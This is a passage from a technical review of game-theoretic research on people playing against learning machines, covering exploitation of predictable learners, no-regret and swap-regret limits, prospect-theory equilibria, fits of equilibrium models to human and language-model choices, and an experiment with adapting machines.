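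| Round | Attraction of email | Attraction of malware | Defender protects against | Machine attacks with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Email | Malware |
| 2 | −0.55 | 0.28 | Malware | Email |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.30 | Email | Malware |
| 4 | −0.75 | 0.00 | Malware | Email |

After the first loss, the attraction of email falls by 0.55. Choosing malware would have won 1, but a payoff the defender didn't receive counts half, so malware's attraction rises by 0.275. The defender switches, and so does the machine. Even in round 3, when the two attractions are only 0.08 apart, the machine can predict the defender's choice with more than 99.9% certainty. If τ were 1, its prediction with the same gap would be right only 52% of the time.

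A machine that tracked the attractions exactly could therefore win almost every round after the first. Unlike the model human, a person might well notice the repeated losses, and could hold the machine to an average payoff of zero by choosing each move by coin toss.

The researchers also simulated a coordination game between a traffic light and a driver, and an anti-coordination game between two companies launching a product. The first column of scores below is for games in which a second model human plays the machine's part.

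| Game | Player | Two model humans | Machine knows the parameters | Machine is unsure of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Machine | 0.330 | 0.439 | 0.368 |
| Coordination | Model human | 0.327 | 0.408 | 0.329 |
| Anti-coordination | Machine | 0.210 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
| Anti-coordination | Model human | 0.239 | −0.501 | −0.502 |
| Zero-sum | Machine | 0.016 | 0.360 | 0.251 |

These scores are useful for comparing columns but are evidently not average payoffs per round. In the coordination game, two model humans who settled on the worse of the two matching outcomes would average 0.5 each, but their score in the table is about 0.33.

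Both sides gain in the coordination game because both do best when the light is green and the driver drives. The machine can bring this about more reliably by planning. The researchers also report that the machine steered the driver towards stopping at a green light, which they describe as favourable. This is odd because, under their payoffs, stopping at green earns the machine 0.2 instead of 0.8 and the driver 0.1 instead of 0.8.

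In the anti-coordination game, each company targets either the high-end market or the mass market. If both choose the mass market, each earns 0.5. If only one chooses the high-end market, it earns 1 and the other loses 0.5. If both choose the high-end market, each loses 1. The machine keeps targeting the high-end market, and the model human learns that it loses less by choosing the mass market. The machine has in effect become a Stackelberg leader without announcing anything. A person might accept a larger loss for a while to force the machine out of the high-end market, but the model human, an EWA learner, cannot plan that.

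In the last column, the machine has two candidate sets of parameters for the person, the second with κ = 0.6 and δ = 0.4. It prepares a plan for each set. After each choice the person makes, it assigns more probability to the set that better predicted that choice, then follows the plan for the more likely set. The machine keeps almost all of its advantage in the anti-coordination game and about two-thirds in the zero-sum game, but only about a third in the coordination game, where the person's gain nearly disappears. This is a mild test of uncertainty because the two sets are similar and one of them is always correct.

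The earlier simulations against Q-learners gave similar results. Two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated about 95% of the time. When a planning machine replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60% because the machine defected while inducing the learner to cooperate. The machine's score rose from 0.104 to 0.205. In a three-player game where everyone's interests matched, a planner raised all three scores from 0.159 to 0.240. When the planner's interests opposed those of two learners, the learners' scores fell from 0.147 to 0.081.

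Arslantas and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much a planner can lose by dividing the state into intervals. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and the settings they used in two-action games, this bound is more than 30 times the largest total anyone could earn, so the evidence that the plans are good comes from the simulations.

The basic idea is much older. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "teacher" that trains a simple Q-learner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, using a plan computed over about 40,000 states.

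### What a strategic player can extract from a no-regret learner

The simulations cover particular games and parameters. Some theoretical work gives more general limits by assuming only that the learner's average regret against the best single action goes to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that a strategic player can earn almost the Stackelberg payoff per round against any no-regret learner. The player uses the Stackelberg leader's strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly best for the learner. A learner that kept choosing anything else would build up regret. The result requires that none of the learner's actions can be replaced by a mix of its other actions that does at least as well in every case. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*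 (2022) gives the same guarantee, under mild conditions, when the learner has private information.

The strategic player can do even better against some learners. Deng and colleagues give an example, shown here with one small payoff set to 0.1. The strategic player chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

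The Stackelberg payoff is 0. The row player would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but the learner prefers Middle if the row player plays Bottom more than half the time.

Now suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The row player plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | Learner's next choice |
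|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | End of game |

Middle is the best reply to Bottom, which the row player plays from round 501, but Middle's total payoff is so far behind that the learner never plays it. The row player earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. The learner finishes with 0 and has no regret, because no single action played in every round would have earned it more.

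This works against all "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. They include multiplicative weights, one of the most widely used no-regret algorithms. As in the EWA simulations, the strategic player treats the learner's totals as a state to control. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best plan in general.

A stricter standard, no swap regret, prevents this manipulation. It requires that the learner could not have done better by replacing one action with another in every round where it used the first. The learner in the example fails this standard, because playing Middle instead of Right in those 450 rounds would have earned it 450 more. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that a learner with no swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action it takes.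 When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, in which Middle is soon ahead.

A learner with no swap regret is provably safe. Across the rounds in which it chose a given action, that action was close to a best response to the strategic player's average play in those rounds. The strategic player therefore earned no more in them than a leader could have earned by committing to that average, which is at most the Stackelberg payoff.

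Deng and colleagues proved that the Stackelberg payoff is also the limit in two other cases. In zero-sum games, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to protect the learner. It is also enough when the learner has only two actions, because no regret then implies no swap regret.

These limits describe the long run, and a match against a person may well end before they give the learner much protection. Hartline gives an example in which the leader's Stackelberg payoff is 0 and the learner's best reply is better than the alternative by only 0.01. If the learner's average regret is still 0.005, the leader can earn 0.5 per round, and the protection is almost entirely lost.

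Protection against manipulation is harder to define in games with hidden information, such as poker. A player can describe the same randomised strategy as different mixtures of complete plans, so "replacing an action" can mean several things. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) introduced a version of swap regret called profile swap regret and proved that a learner cannot be manipulated in such games exactly when its profile swap regret vanishes. Calculating this regret from a record of play is NP-hard, but they found an efficient algorithm that keeps it low.

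*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strategic player facing several learners may be able to manipulate them as a group even if each has no swap regret. The paper's algorithms prevent this, but the learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round.

The EWA defender in the email and malware game is not a no-regret learner. The game is zero-sum with a value of 0, so a no-regret learner would break even in the long run. The defender in the worked example loses 1 per round, while always protecting against email would have broken even. Hartline proves that any learner whose choices an opponent can predict with certainty may suffer lasting regret, and a τ of 0.01 makes the defender almost that predictable.

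The weakness comes from the parameters, not from EWA itself. If α is 0 and both κ and δ are 1, the attractions are total payoffs and EWA becomes multiplicative weights. For a game of 100 rounds with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the setting Hartline recommends corresponds to a τ of about 12.5, over a thousand times the value in the simulations. How much a machine could extract from a real person therefore depends heavily on how predictable that person is, which is assumed in these simulations rather than measured.

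### Prospect theory and equilibrium

EWA changes how a player learns but not how much it values each payoff. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, changes those values. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses it to represent the human side of a game.

In prospect theory people judge each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as what they are used to earning. With typical parameters, the value of an outcome is:

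value of a gain of x = x^0.88

value of a loss of x = −2.25 × x^0.88

A loss therefore hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. The exponent makes people less sensitive to each additional unit. People also distort probabilities, replacing a probability p of a gain by:

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The probability-weighting parameter is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 99% chance as 91%. Someone with these preferences would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least $274. When a gamble has more than two outcomes, the modern version of prospect theory applies the weights to the probability of doing at least as well as each gain, or at least as badly as each loss.

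With these preferences, a game may have no Nash equilibrium. In an ordinary mixed equilibrium, a player is indifferent between two actions and so is willing to randomise between them. Under prospect theory, a player who is indifferent between two actions may still prefer either one to randomising. Suppose someone finds a sure gain of $100 exactly as attractive as a 50% chance of $267.50. By the formulas above, tossing a coin to decide between the two is worth only as much as a sure $96, which is less than either option. If the only candidate for an equilibrium requires such a player to randomise, the game has no equilibrium.

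Equilibrium in beliefs avoids the problem by treating the probabilities as each player's beliefs about what the other will do, so nobody has to randomise. Each player may assign positive probability only to strategies that are best responses for the other player. Waldner and colleagues report that Phillip Leclerc proved in a 2014 dissertation that such an equilibrium exists in every finite game with simultaneous moves, under mild conditions on the reference points.

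Leclerc applied the idea to a game studied by the economist Jack Ochs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the ordinary Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability 0.5 and Column plays Left with probability 0.2. Leclerc found that under prospect theory no Nash equilibrium exists, but there is an equilibrium in beliefs, where the probability is still about 0.5 for Up but only about 0.05 for Left.

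The probability of Left changes mainly because Row overweights small chances. Row wins 4 by playing Up when Column plays Left, and overweighting that chance means Left must be rarer before Row stops preferring Up. With a reference point of zero, Row finds Up and Down equally attractive when the probability of Left is about 0.12. The exact figure depends on the reference point and on how the model treats randomising.

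### Machines against players with prospect-theory preferences

Waldner and colleagues simulated three kinds of player. The AI is a Q-learner that maximises its average payoff. The "learning human" also uses Q-learning, but applies prospect theory to the learned values when it chooses. The "aware human" has the payoff table from the start and does not learn.

They ran every pairing in seven games with two actions per player. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds, and the results come mostly from the last 5,000. The learners either had no memory of earlier rounds or remembered the last two. They also tried three reference points, one based on the player's own recent payoffs, one on the opponent's recent payoffs, and one on the payoff the player expected. The table gives the results for learners without memory.

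| Game | Two aware humans | Learning human against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Both defect |
| Matching pennies | Each action half the time | AI strays from equilibrium and earns less |
| Stag hunt | Both choose the better equilibrium | The same, except with one reference point |
| Battle of the sexes | Each insists on its favourite; both earn 0 | Human mostly gives way |
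| Chicken | Both refuse to swerve; each loses 10 per round | Human does better with two of three reference points |

Neither side had a consistent advantage. The learning human never beat another type of player in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places. In Chicken, it often did as well as or better than the AI. Waldner and colleagues present the model as a framework for comparing preferences, not as a prediction of what people will do.

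The aware human's disastrous results come mostly from its decision rule rather than from prospect theory. It works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then picks the action that gives it the best result. It therefore acts like a Stackelberg leader, whose opponent sees its move before responding, although both players actually move at once. In Chicken, each aware human expects the other to swerve, so neither swerves. A player with ordinary preferences who followed the same rule would make the same choices.

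The rule also explains why two aware humans seem to find the equilibrium in matching pennies. Each expects to lose whatever it does, so its two actions tie and it picks at random. The learners break ties in a similar way whenever two actions have values within 0.1 of each other. Some of the half-and-half outcomes may therefore come from tie-breaking rather than from learning the equilibrium.

Prospect theory had its largest effect in Ochs' game. With two of the three reference points and no memory, it changed almost half of the learning human's choices in some pairings. Play clustered around several points. In some pairings each action had a probability of about a half, while in others the probability of Left was about 0.1. With memory, some pairings ended near 0.5 for Up and 0.2 for Left, the ordinary Nash equilibrium. None ended at Leclerc's equilibrium in beliefs.

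Waldner and colleagues also tested a game based on a counterexample by the economist Vincent Crawford, in which players with prospect-theory preferences are supposed to have no equilibrium. All the players settled on a single action, which the researchers took as confirmation. But with the payoffs they print, one of Row's actions is better than the other whatever Column does. Ordinary theory therefore also predicts a single action for each player, so the result is not evidence for or against prospect theory. These payoffs also explain why two AIs behaved the same way, which the researchers attributed to noise in learning.

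Several other results remain unexplained. In the prisoner's dilemma without memory, the learning human cooperated about 10% of the time against an aware human, but only when its reference point was based on the opponent's payoffs. With memory, a similar anomaly appeared between two learning humans when their reference points were based on their own payoffs. The learned values fluctuated around zero in the first case and became very large in the second, so the two anomalies do not seem to share a simple cause.

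In the battle of the sexes with memory, a learning human and an AI each settled on playing their first action about 35% of the time. The learning human did so even in runs where its learned values clearly favoured one action. Waldner and colleagues suggest this may be a new equilibrium but did not prove it.

In matching pennies with memory, the learning human sometimes chose one action nine times as often as the other, yet both sides usually earned about the same. If the opponent plays each action half the time, every strategy earns the same on average, which could explain this result. Similar average payoffs therefore don't rule out a habit that an opponent able to plan, like the machine in the EWA simulations, could exploit.

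## How well equilibrium models fit recorded choices

In the simulations, researchers decided in advance how the simulated human would behave. Records of real choices show whether people behave that way. For each model, researchers compare the predicted frequency of each action with how often people chose it. Most of this evidence comes from 2×2 games, in which two people each choose between two actions at the same time.

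### Twelve games played for 200 rounds

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, recruited 864 students at the University of Bonn and divided them into 108 groups of eight, with four students in each role. Each student played one game for 200 rounds and kept the same role throughout. In every round, students faced a random opponent from their own group, then saw what that opponent had chosen and earned.

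Each of the twelve games has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise. In six of them the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so the players' interests are opposed, as in a zero-sum game. This is the first game, with player 1's payoff listed first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Up is better than Down for player 1 only if player 2 chooses Left with probability above 10/11. In the Nash equilibrium, player 2 chooses Left with probability 10/11 and player 1 chooses Up with probability 1/11.

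Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium and logit QRE with three less familiar models. In action-sampling equilibrium, each player remembers seven of the other side's past choices and best-responds to them. Player 1 in this game therefore chooses Up only when all seven are Left. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls six past payoffs from each action and picks the action with the higher total.

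In impulse balance equilibrium, players react to missed payoffs instead of optimising. After each round, a player has an impulse towards the other action if it would have paid more. The size of the impulse is the payoff missed, and any shortfall below what the player could have guaranteed counts twice. Player 1 can guarantee 9 by choosing Down. Choosing Up against Right pays 0, so the impulse towards Down is 19, made up of the missed payoff of 10 and the shortfall of 9. Choosing Down against Left produces an impulse of only 1 towards Up. In equilibrium, each player's average impulses in the two directions are equal.

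The table shows the predictions for the first game. The last column gives the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies, averaged over all twelve games, using the figures published in 2008.

| Model | Up | Left | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse balance | 6.8% | 58.0% | 0.010 |
| Payoff sampling | 7.1% | 64.5% | 0.010 |
| Action sampling | 5.7% | 66.4% | 0.012 |
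| Logit QRE (λ = 8.84) | 7.0% | 88.2% | 0.028 |
| Nash | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.032 |
| Observed | 7.9% | 69.0% | |

Groups playing the same game behaved differently, so even a model that predicted every game's average perfectly would have scored 0.006. The three newer models came close to that limit, and Selten and Chmura concluded that these models clearly outperformed both QRE and Nash equilibrium.

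### The dispute over the ranking

That conclusion rested partly on computational errors. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected them in a comment on *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games* and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst, while the other four models fit about equally well.

The original λ of 8.84 was far too high, which made QRE almost the same as Nash equilibrium. None of the later estimates exceeded 3.62. In the first game, lowering λ to 1 changes the QRE prediction to 4% for Up and 63% for Left, and its squared distance to the observed averages falls from 0.037 to 0.005.

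In a reply also titled *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four models tie. Using a different significance test, they found that payoff sampling still beat QRE across the twelve games. Action sampling did too, but only at the 10% significance level. Impulse balance beat QRE only in the six games that are not constant-sum. QRE did not significantly beat any of the other three models.

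The two sides also disagreed about why impulse balance fits well. Brunner and colleagues suspected that it does so because it counts losses twice. When they added double counting to the other non-Nash models and applied them to data from earlier experiments, those models fit better than impulse balance. Selten and colleagues replied that in their own twelve games, double counting made both sampling models fit worse and made no significant overall difference to QRE.

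Differences in choices between paired games count against QRE whatever the value of λ. Selten and Chmura made six of the games by adding constants to payoffs in the other six, without changing any gain from switching actions. Nash equilibrium, logit QRE with the same λ and action sampling therefore predict the same choices in both games of a pair. But people chose Up 8% of the time in the first game and 14% in its counterpart, while Left fell from 69% to 56%. Variation between groups is too small to explain these changes.

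Selten and Chmura insisted on a single λ for all twelve games. A model predicts only two frequencies in each 2×2 game, so they argued that fitting a separate λ to each game "does half the job". Brunner and colleagues considered models with adjustable parameters more suitable for empirical work.

Selten and Chmura also warned that their results might not apply when the same two people play each other repeatedly. Such players have more reason to be unpredictable, which could bring their play closer to Nash equilibrium. A person who plays many rounds against one machine is in the same position.

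### First encounters

Selten and Chmura's students had 200 rounds to adjust. Other research examines how people play a game they are seeing for the first time, without feedback. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* compares level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal models on choices from many earlier experiments. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) report in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* that quantal cognitive hierarchy predicted those choices best. This model combines two earlier ideas, that people reason at different levels and that they respond noisily to what they expect.

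Like others of its type, this model depends on an assumption about level-0 players, who choose without considering what others will do. Wright and Leyton-Brown point to growing evidence that a substantial fraction of real people choose this way, and add that their choices need not be random or thoughtless.

Researchers can use neural networks to measure how much these models miss, because a network can learn any regular pattern that links a game's payoffs to people's choices, without assumptions about how people reason. *The Learning Approach to Games* (İşeri and Bayraktar, 2026) reports that Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown found that a neural network outperformed all the behavioural models.

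Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They generated 2,416 different 2×2 games, 17 times as many as the largest earlier collection, and recorded 93,460 choices by 4,900 people recruited online. Each person played 20 games against changing opponents and did not see the results between games.

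Completeness here measures how well a model predicts choices in games left out of the fitting. It is 0% for a model that predicts at random and 100% for one that predicts as well as the neural network.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 reasoning with logit errors and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with noise that depends on the game | 96% |
| Reasoning level and noise both depend on the game | 97% |

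The 82% model uses the same parameters for every game, so a few parameters capture most of what the network learned about people.

To find out what was missing, Zhu and colleagues kept the logit rule but used a second neural network to set λ for each game from its payoffs, and another to set how noisy the person believes the opponent to be. Together these changes closed most of the gap. Variation in people's own noise mattered more than variation in their beliefs about others' noise.

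People's choices were noisier in games that were harder to think through, such as those that took more steps of reasoning to solve or had very unequal payoffs. Zhu and colleagues combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games. In games that scored higher, people took longer to choose and were less sure of their choices, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounts for about 5% of the variation in each.

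This variation makes it risky for a machine to estimate a person's λ in one game and use it in another. In the earlier example with columns A to D, even a small error in λ made exploiting the person a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues also left out the kind of game that Selten and Chmura examined. They generated only games with at least one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, which excludes matching pennies and any other 2×2 game where players must randomise to be in equilibrium. The completeness scores are therefore little guide to how well people hide their intentions, which is central to poker.

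İşeri and Bayraktar object to this whole approach, including the neural networks, because each model maps a description of the game to a distribution of choices and leaves out how a player observes, forms expectations and changes course. In their example, someone who randomises evenly in a rock-paper-scissors tournament cannot be exploited but is very unlikely to win. A player who wants to win tries to predict opponents and mislead them, which a model fitted to first choices cannot represent.

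### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

Every equilibrium model described so far assumes that the two players' choices are independent. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) drops this assumption and proposes a model for games between people, between AI systems, and between people and AI systems.

The starting point is correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of actions from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys.

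Suppose two drivers at a junction each receive 6 if both wait and nothing if both go. If only one goes, that driver receives 7 and the other 2. A mediator picks "both wait", "only the first goes" or "only the second goes" with probability 1/3 each, and tells each driver only their own instruction. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so going yields 7 and waiting yields 6. A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting yields 4 on average and going yields 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each receives 5 on average, compared with 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where each driver randomises independently.

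Let ρ(a, c) be the probability that a player is told to take action a while the other player is told to take c, and let u be the first player's payoff. The gain from switching to b whenever told to take a is:

gain = sum over c of ρ(a, c) × [u(b, c) − u(a, c)]

In a correlated equilibrium, no player can expect to gain by switching from a recommended action to another. Zhao and colleagues allow gains up to a slack, γ, which can differ for each player and each recommended action. Many distributions over outcomes usually satisfy these limits. Correlated quantal response equilibrium (CQRE) selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the closest to making all outcomes equally likely. The result is an ordinary correlated equilibrium if every slack is zero, and all outcomes have the same probability if the slacks are large enough.

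In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects whenever told to cooperate gains 5 if the other cooperates (12 instead of 7) and 4 if the other defects (4 instead of 0). With no slack, the mediator can never recommend cooperation. The first column below gives the CQRE probabilities with a slack of 0.63 for each player. The second gives the probabilities if the players chose independently with the same overall rate of cooperation.

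| Outcome | CQRE | Independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| Both defect | 70.3% | 71.4% |

Under CQRE, each player cooperates 15.5% of the time, close to the 16% under logit QRE when λ is 0.4. But CQRE makes mutual cooperation about half as likely as it would be if the players chose independently, as they do in logit QRE.

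The gain is weighted by how often the mediator recommends an action, so the same slack allows much larger mistakes when the action is rarely recommended. If the mediator recommends an action 1% of the time, a slack of 0.01 allows an average loss of 1 each time the player takes it. The counterfactual values used by Milec and colleagues have a similar effect in rare situations.

Zhao and colleagues prove that exactly one CQRE exists for any given slacks. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, which satisfies the constraints even when the slacks are zero, so at least one distribution qualifies. The constraints are linear, so any mixture of two qualifying distributions also qualifies. Entropy is strictly concave, so an even mixture of two different distributions has higher entropy than the average of their entropies. If two distributions tied for the highest entropy, their even mixture would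 have higher entropy than either, so only one can have the maximum.

The theory does not determine the slacks, so a researcher has to estimate them from the choices the model is meant to explain.

### The comparison with logit QRE

Zhao and colleagues tested CQRE on Selten and Chmura's human data and on 201,600 choices they collected from six OpenAI models in the same twelve games. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a mini version of each. Each request showed the model the payoffs and asked for a single action, without any history or explanation.

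They measured fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

divergence = sum over outcomes of observed frequency × ln(observed frequency / predicted probability)

For every game and pair of players, they chose the slacks and the λ that made the divergence as small as possible.

| Players | Sets of data | CQRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
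| AI and AI | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Human and AI | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

CQRE reduced the average divergence by 57% for people and by 3% for pairs of language models. Logit QRE fit the human–AI data better than CQRE did.

No person played against an AI in this study. Zhao and colleagues constructed the human–AI data by multiplying the frequencies of people's choices against other people by the frequencies of the language models' choices. Multiplying them makes the two players' choices independent, as logit QRE assumes. It also assumes that people who had spent 200 rounds adjusting to each other would have chosen the same way against an AI. The human–AI row therefore cannot show which model would better predict real play between people and AI.

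CQRE's advantage on the human data comes partly from extra parameters. In a 2×2 game it has four slacks, one for each action of each player, while logit QRE has a single λ. The four outcomes have only three independent frequencies, because they must add up to one, so the model has more parameters than there are numbers to explain. Zhao and colleagues also fitted versions with fewer slacks:

| Model | Parameters per game | Average divergence on human data |
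|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.0847 |
| Logit QRE | 1 | 0.0093 |
| CQRE, one shared slack | 1 | 0.0072 |
| CQRE, one slack per player | 2 | 0.0057 |
| CQRE, one slack per action | 4 | 0.0040 |

When each model has one parameter, CQRE's advantage shrinks from 57% to about 23%, and it fits better in six games, worse in five and equally well in one. Even with four slacks, CQRE fits clearly better in only four games and clearly worse in one. In the other seven, the difference is too small to tell which model fits better.

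All these figures measure how well the models fit the data used to estimate them. A model with more parameters usually fits better, even if it predicts new choices no better. The human data would have allowed a stricter test. The published records separate the first 100 rounds from the last 100, so Zhao and colleagues could have estimated the slacks on the first half and predicted the second. They could also have required the same slacks in both games of each of Selten and Chmura's pairs. CQRE depends only on the gains from switching actions, so it would then have made the same prediction for both games, although people behaved differently in the two.

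The meaning of correlation in these data is also unclear, because the students had no mediator and could not communicate. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results of different groups, which can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose one group chooses Up 10% of the time and Left 80%, and another chooses Up 20% and Left 60%, with independent choices in both. On average, Up and Left occur together 10% of the time, but the average frequencies of 15% and 70% would imply 10.5% if the choices were independent.

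The language models answered separate requests and could not coordinate either, so any correlation in the AI–AI data must come from chance or from how the researchers arranged the prompts. CQRE's small advantage on this data depends on one game, the counterpart of the first. Without that game, logit QRE fits slightly better on average.

Zhao and colleagues also had the language models play seven games with three, five or seven actions per player. They report that CQRE fitted better for 111 of 147 pairings and logit QRE for 24. However, the logit results for two of these games cannot be right. When λ is 0, logit QRE makes all outcomes equally likely, and no data can diverge from that prediction by more than the logarithm of the number of outcomes. The best-fitting logit QRE should therefore have an average divergence of at most 2.2 in the three-action game, but the reported average is 10.6.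 In one of the five-action games, the limit is 3.2 and the reported average is 7.4. In the other five games, CQRE fitted better for 75 of 105 pairings and logit QRE for 18.

In a three-player game, CQRE fitted better than logit QRE for all 56 combinations of language models, with an average divergence of 0.495 compared with 0.632. CQRE had nine slacks in that game, while logit QRE again had one parameter.

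### Language models compared with people

If language models chose as people do, researchers could use them in place of human subjects, and a program could use them to predict a human opponent's choices. The evidence so far is mixed and comes from models released in 2024 and 2025.

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, compared language models with people in the game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average. The people were 132 students and 130 professionals who knew game theory, and all had played a two-person version. The table also shows the level of reasoning each average guess implies under the level-k model.

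| Player | Average guess | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 | 0.8 |
| Professionals | 27.7 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.7 |

With two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower guess, so the lower guess wins and 0 can never lose. A low guess is therefore sensible whatever a player expects of the opponent. Most of the language models guessed lower than people, but these guesses cannot establish that the models expected their opponents to reason further than people do. About 10% of the students and 36% of the professionals chose 0. None of the language models did, including GPT-4o, although its average level was higher than the professionals'.

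Guesses also vary widely between people, which the averages don't show. In the combined human data, the average guess is 29, but the standard deviation is 28 because many people chose 0 and others guessed far above the average. A program that predicted a guess of about 29 for every opponent would be wrong about most of them.

Telling a model what kind of person to imitate helped only a little. When told to act as a first-year student who knew no game theory, GPT-4o guessed 14 on average, far below the real students' average of 35.6.

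A second study by the same researchers, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), tested 24 ways of setting up a language model. The most elaborate gave the model a detailed biography, asked it what a person like that would do, and had it predict the opponent's guess before making its own. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, this set-up came within 0.02 of the average human level. With the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more elaborate set-ups tended to make the guesses less like people's. Luck may explain part of the close match because so many set-ups were tested, and a set-up that matches the human average doesn't necessarily reproduce the variation between people.

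The choices that Zhao and colleagues collected also suggest that logit QRE describes people far better than language models. In the twelve 2×2 games, its average divergence was 0.0093 for pairs of people and 0.243 for pairs of language models. Experience may account for some of this gap, since the people played 200 rounds with feedback and the language models made each choice as if it were their first. Some of the models also made very few errors in the three-action game, which has an obvious solution. Pairs drawn from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini played its single Nash equilibrium in pure strategies 98% to 99% of the time.

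## Experiments with people playing against adapting machines

When a program plays one side of a game, researchers know exactly how that side learns. They can change its learning rule or speed, keep everything else the same, and see whether people respond as the theory predicts.

In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025), Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden had people play the quadratic game described earlier against an adapting machine. The person picks a number h, the machine picks a number m, and each tries to lower their own cost. Participants moved a cursor left or right to set h and watched a bar whose height showed their current cost. They were told to keep the bar as small as possible. They could not see m or the machine's cost. The machine observed h and knew its own cost function but not the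 person's.

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 new participants from an online platform and a different learning rule for the machine. Each session lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and every participant received $2 regardless of performance.

The table compares the equilibrium predictions with the average results, which follow from the test statistics in the paper. In the first experiment, "start" means the slowest machine and "end" the fastest. In the other two, they mean the first and last of ten rounds of learning.

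| Machine's learning rule | Measure | Start, predicted | Start, observed | End, predicted | End, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its action | Person's action | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Estimates the person's reactions | Person's action | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| | Machine's action | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| | Slope of machine's rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| Adjusts its rule | Person's action | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 |
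| | Machine's action | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.03 |
| | Slope of machine's rule | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

### Speeding up the machine

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent on its action. Sixty times a second, it moved m a fraction α of the way towards its best response, h. In one second, this completes about 16% of the adjustment when α is 0.003, about 45% when it is 0.01, and nearly all of it when it is 0.1. Each participant played against seven values of α from 0 to 1, twice each in random order, for 40 seconds at a time. The program sometimes swapped left and right so that people could not memorise the best position.

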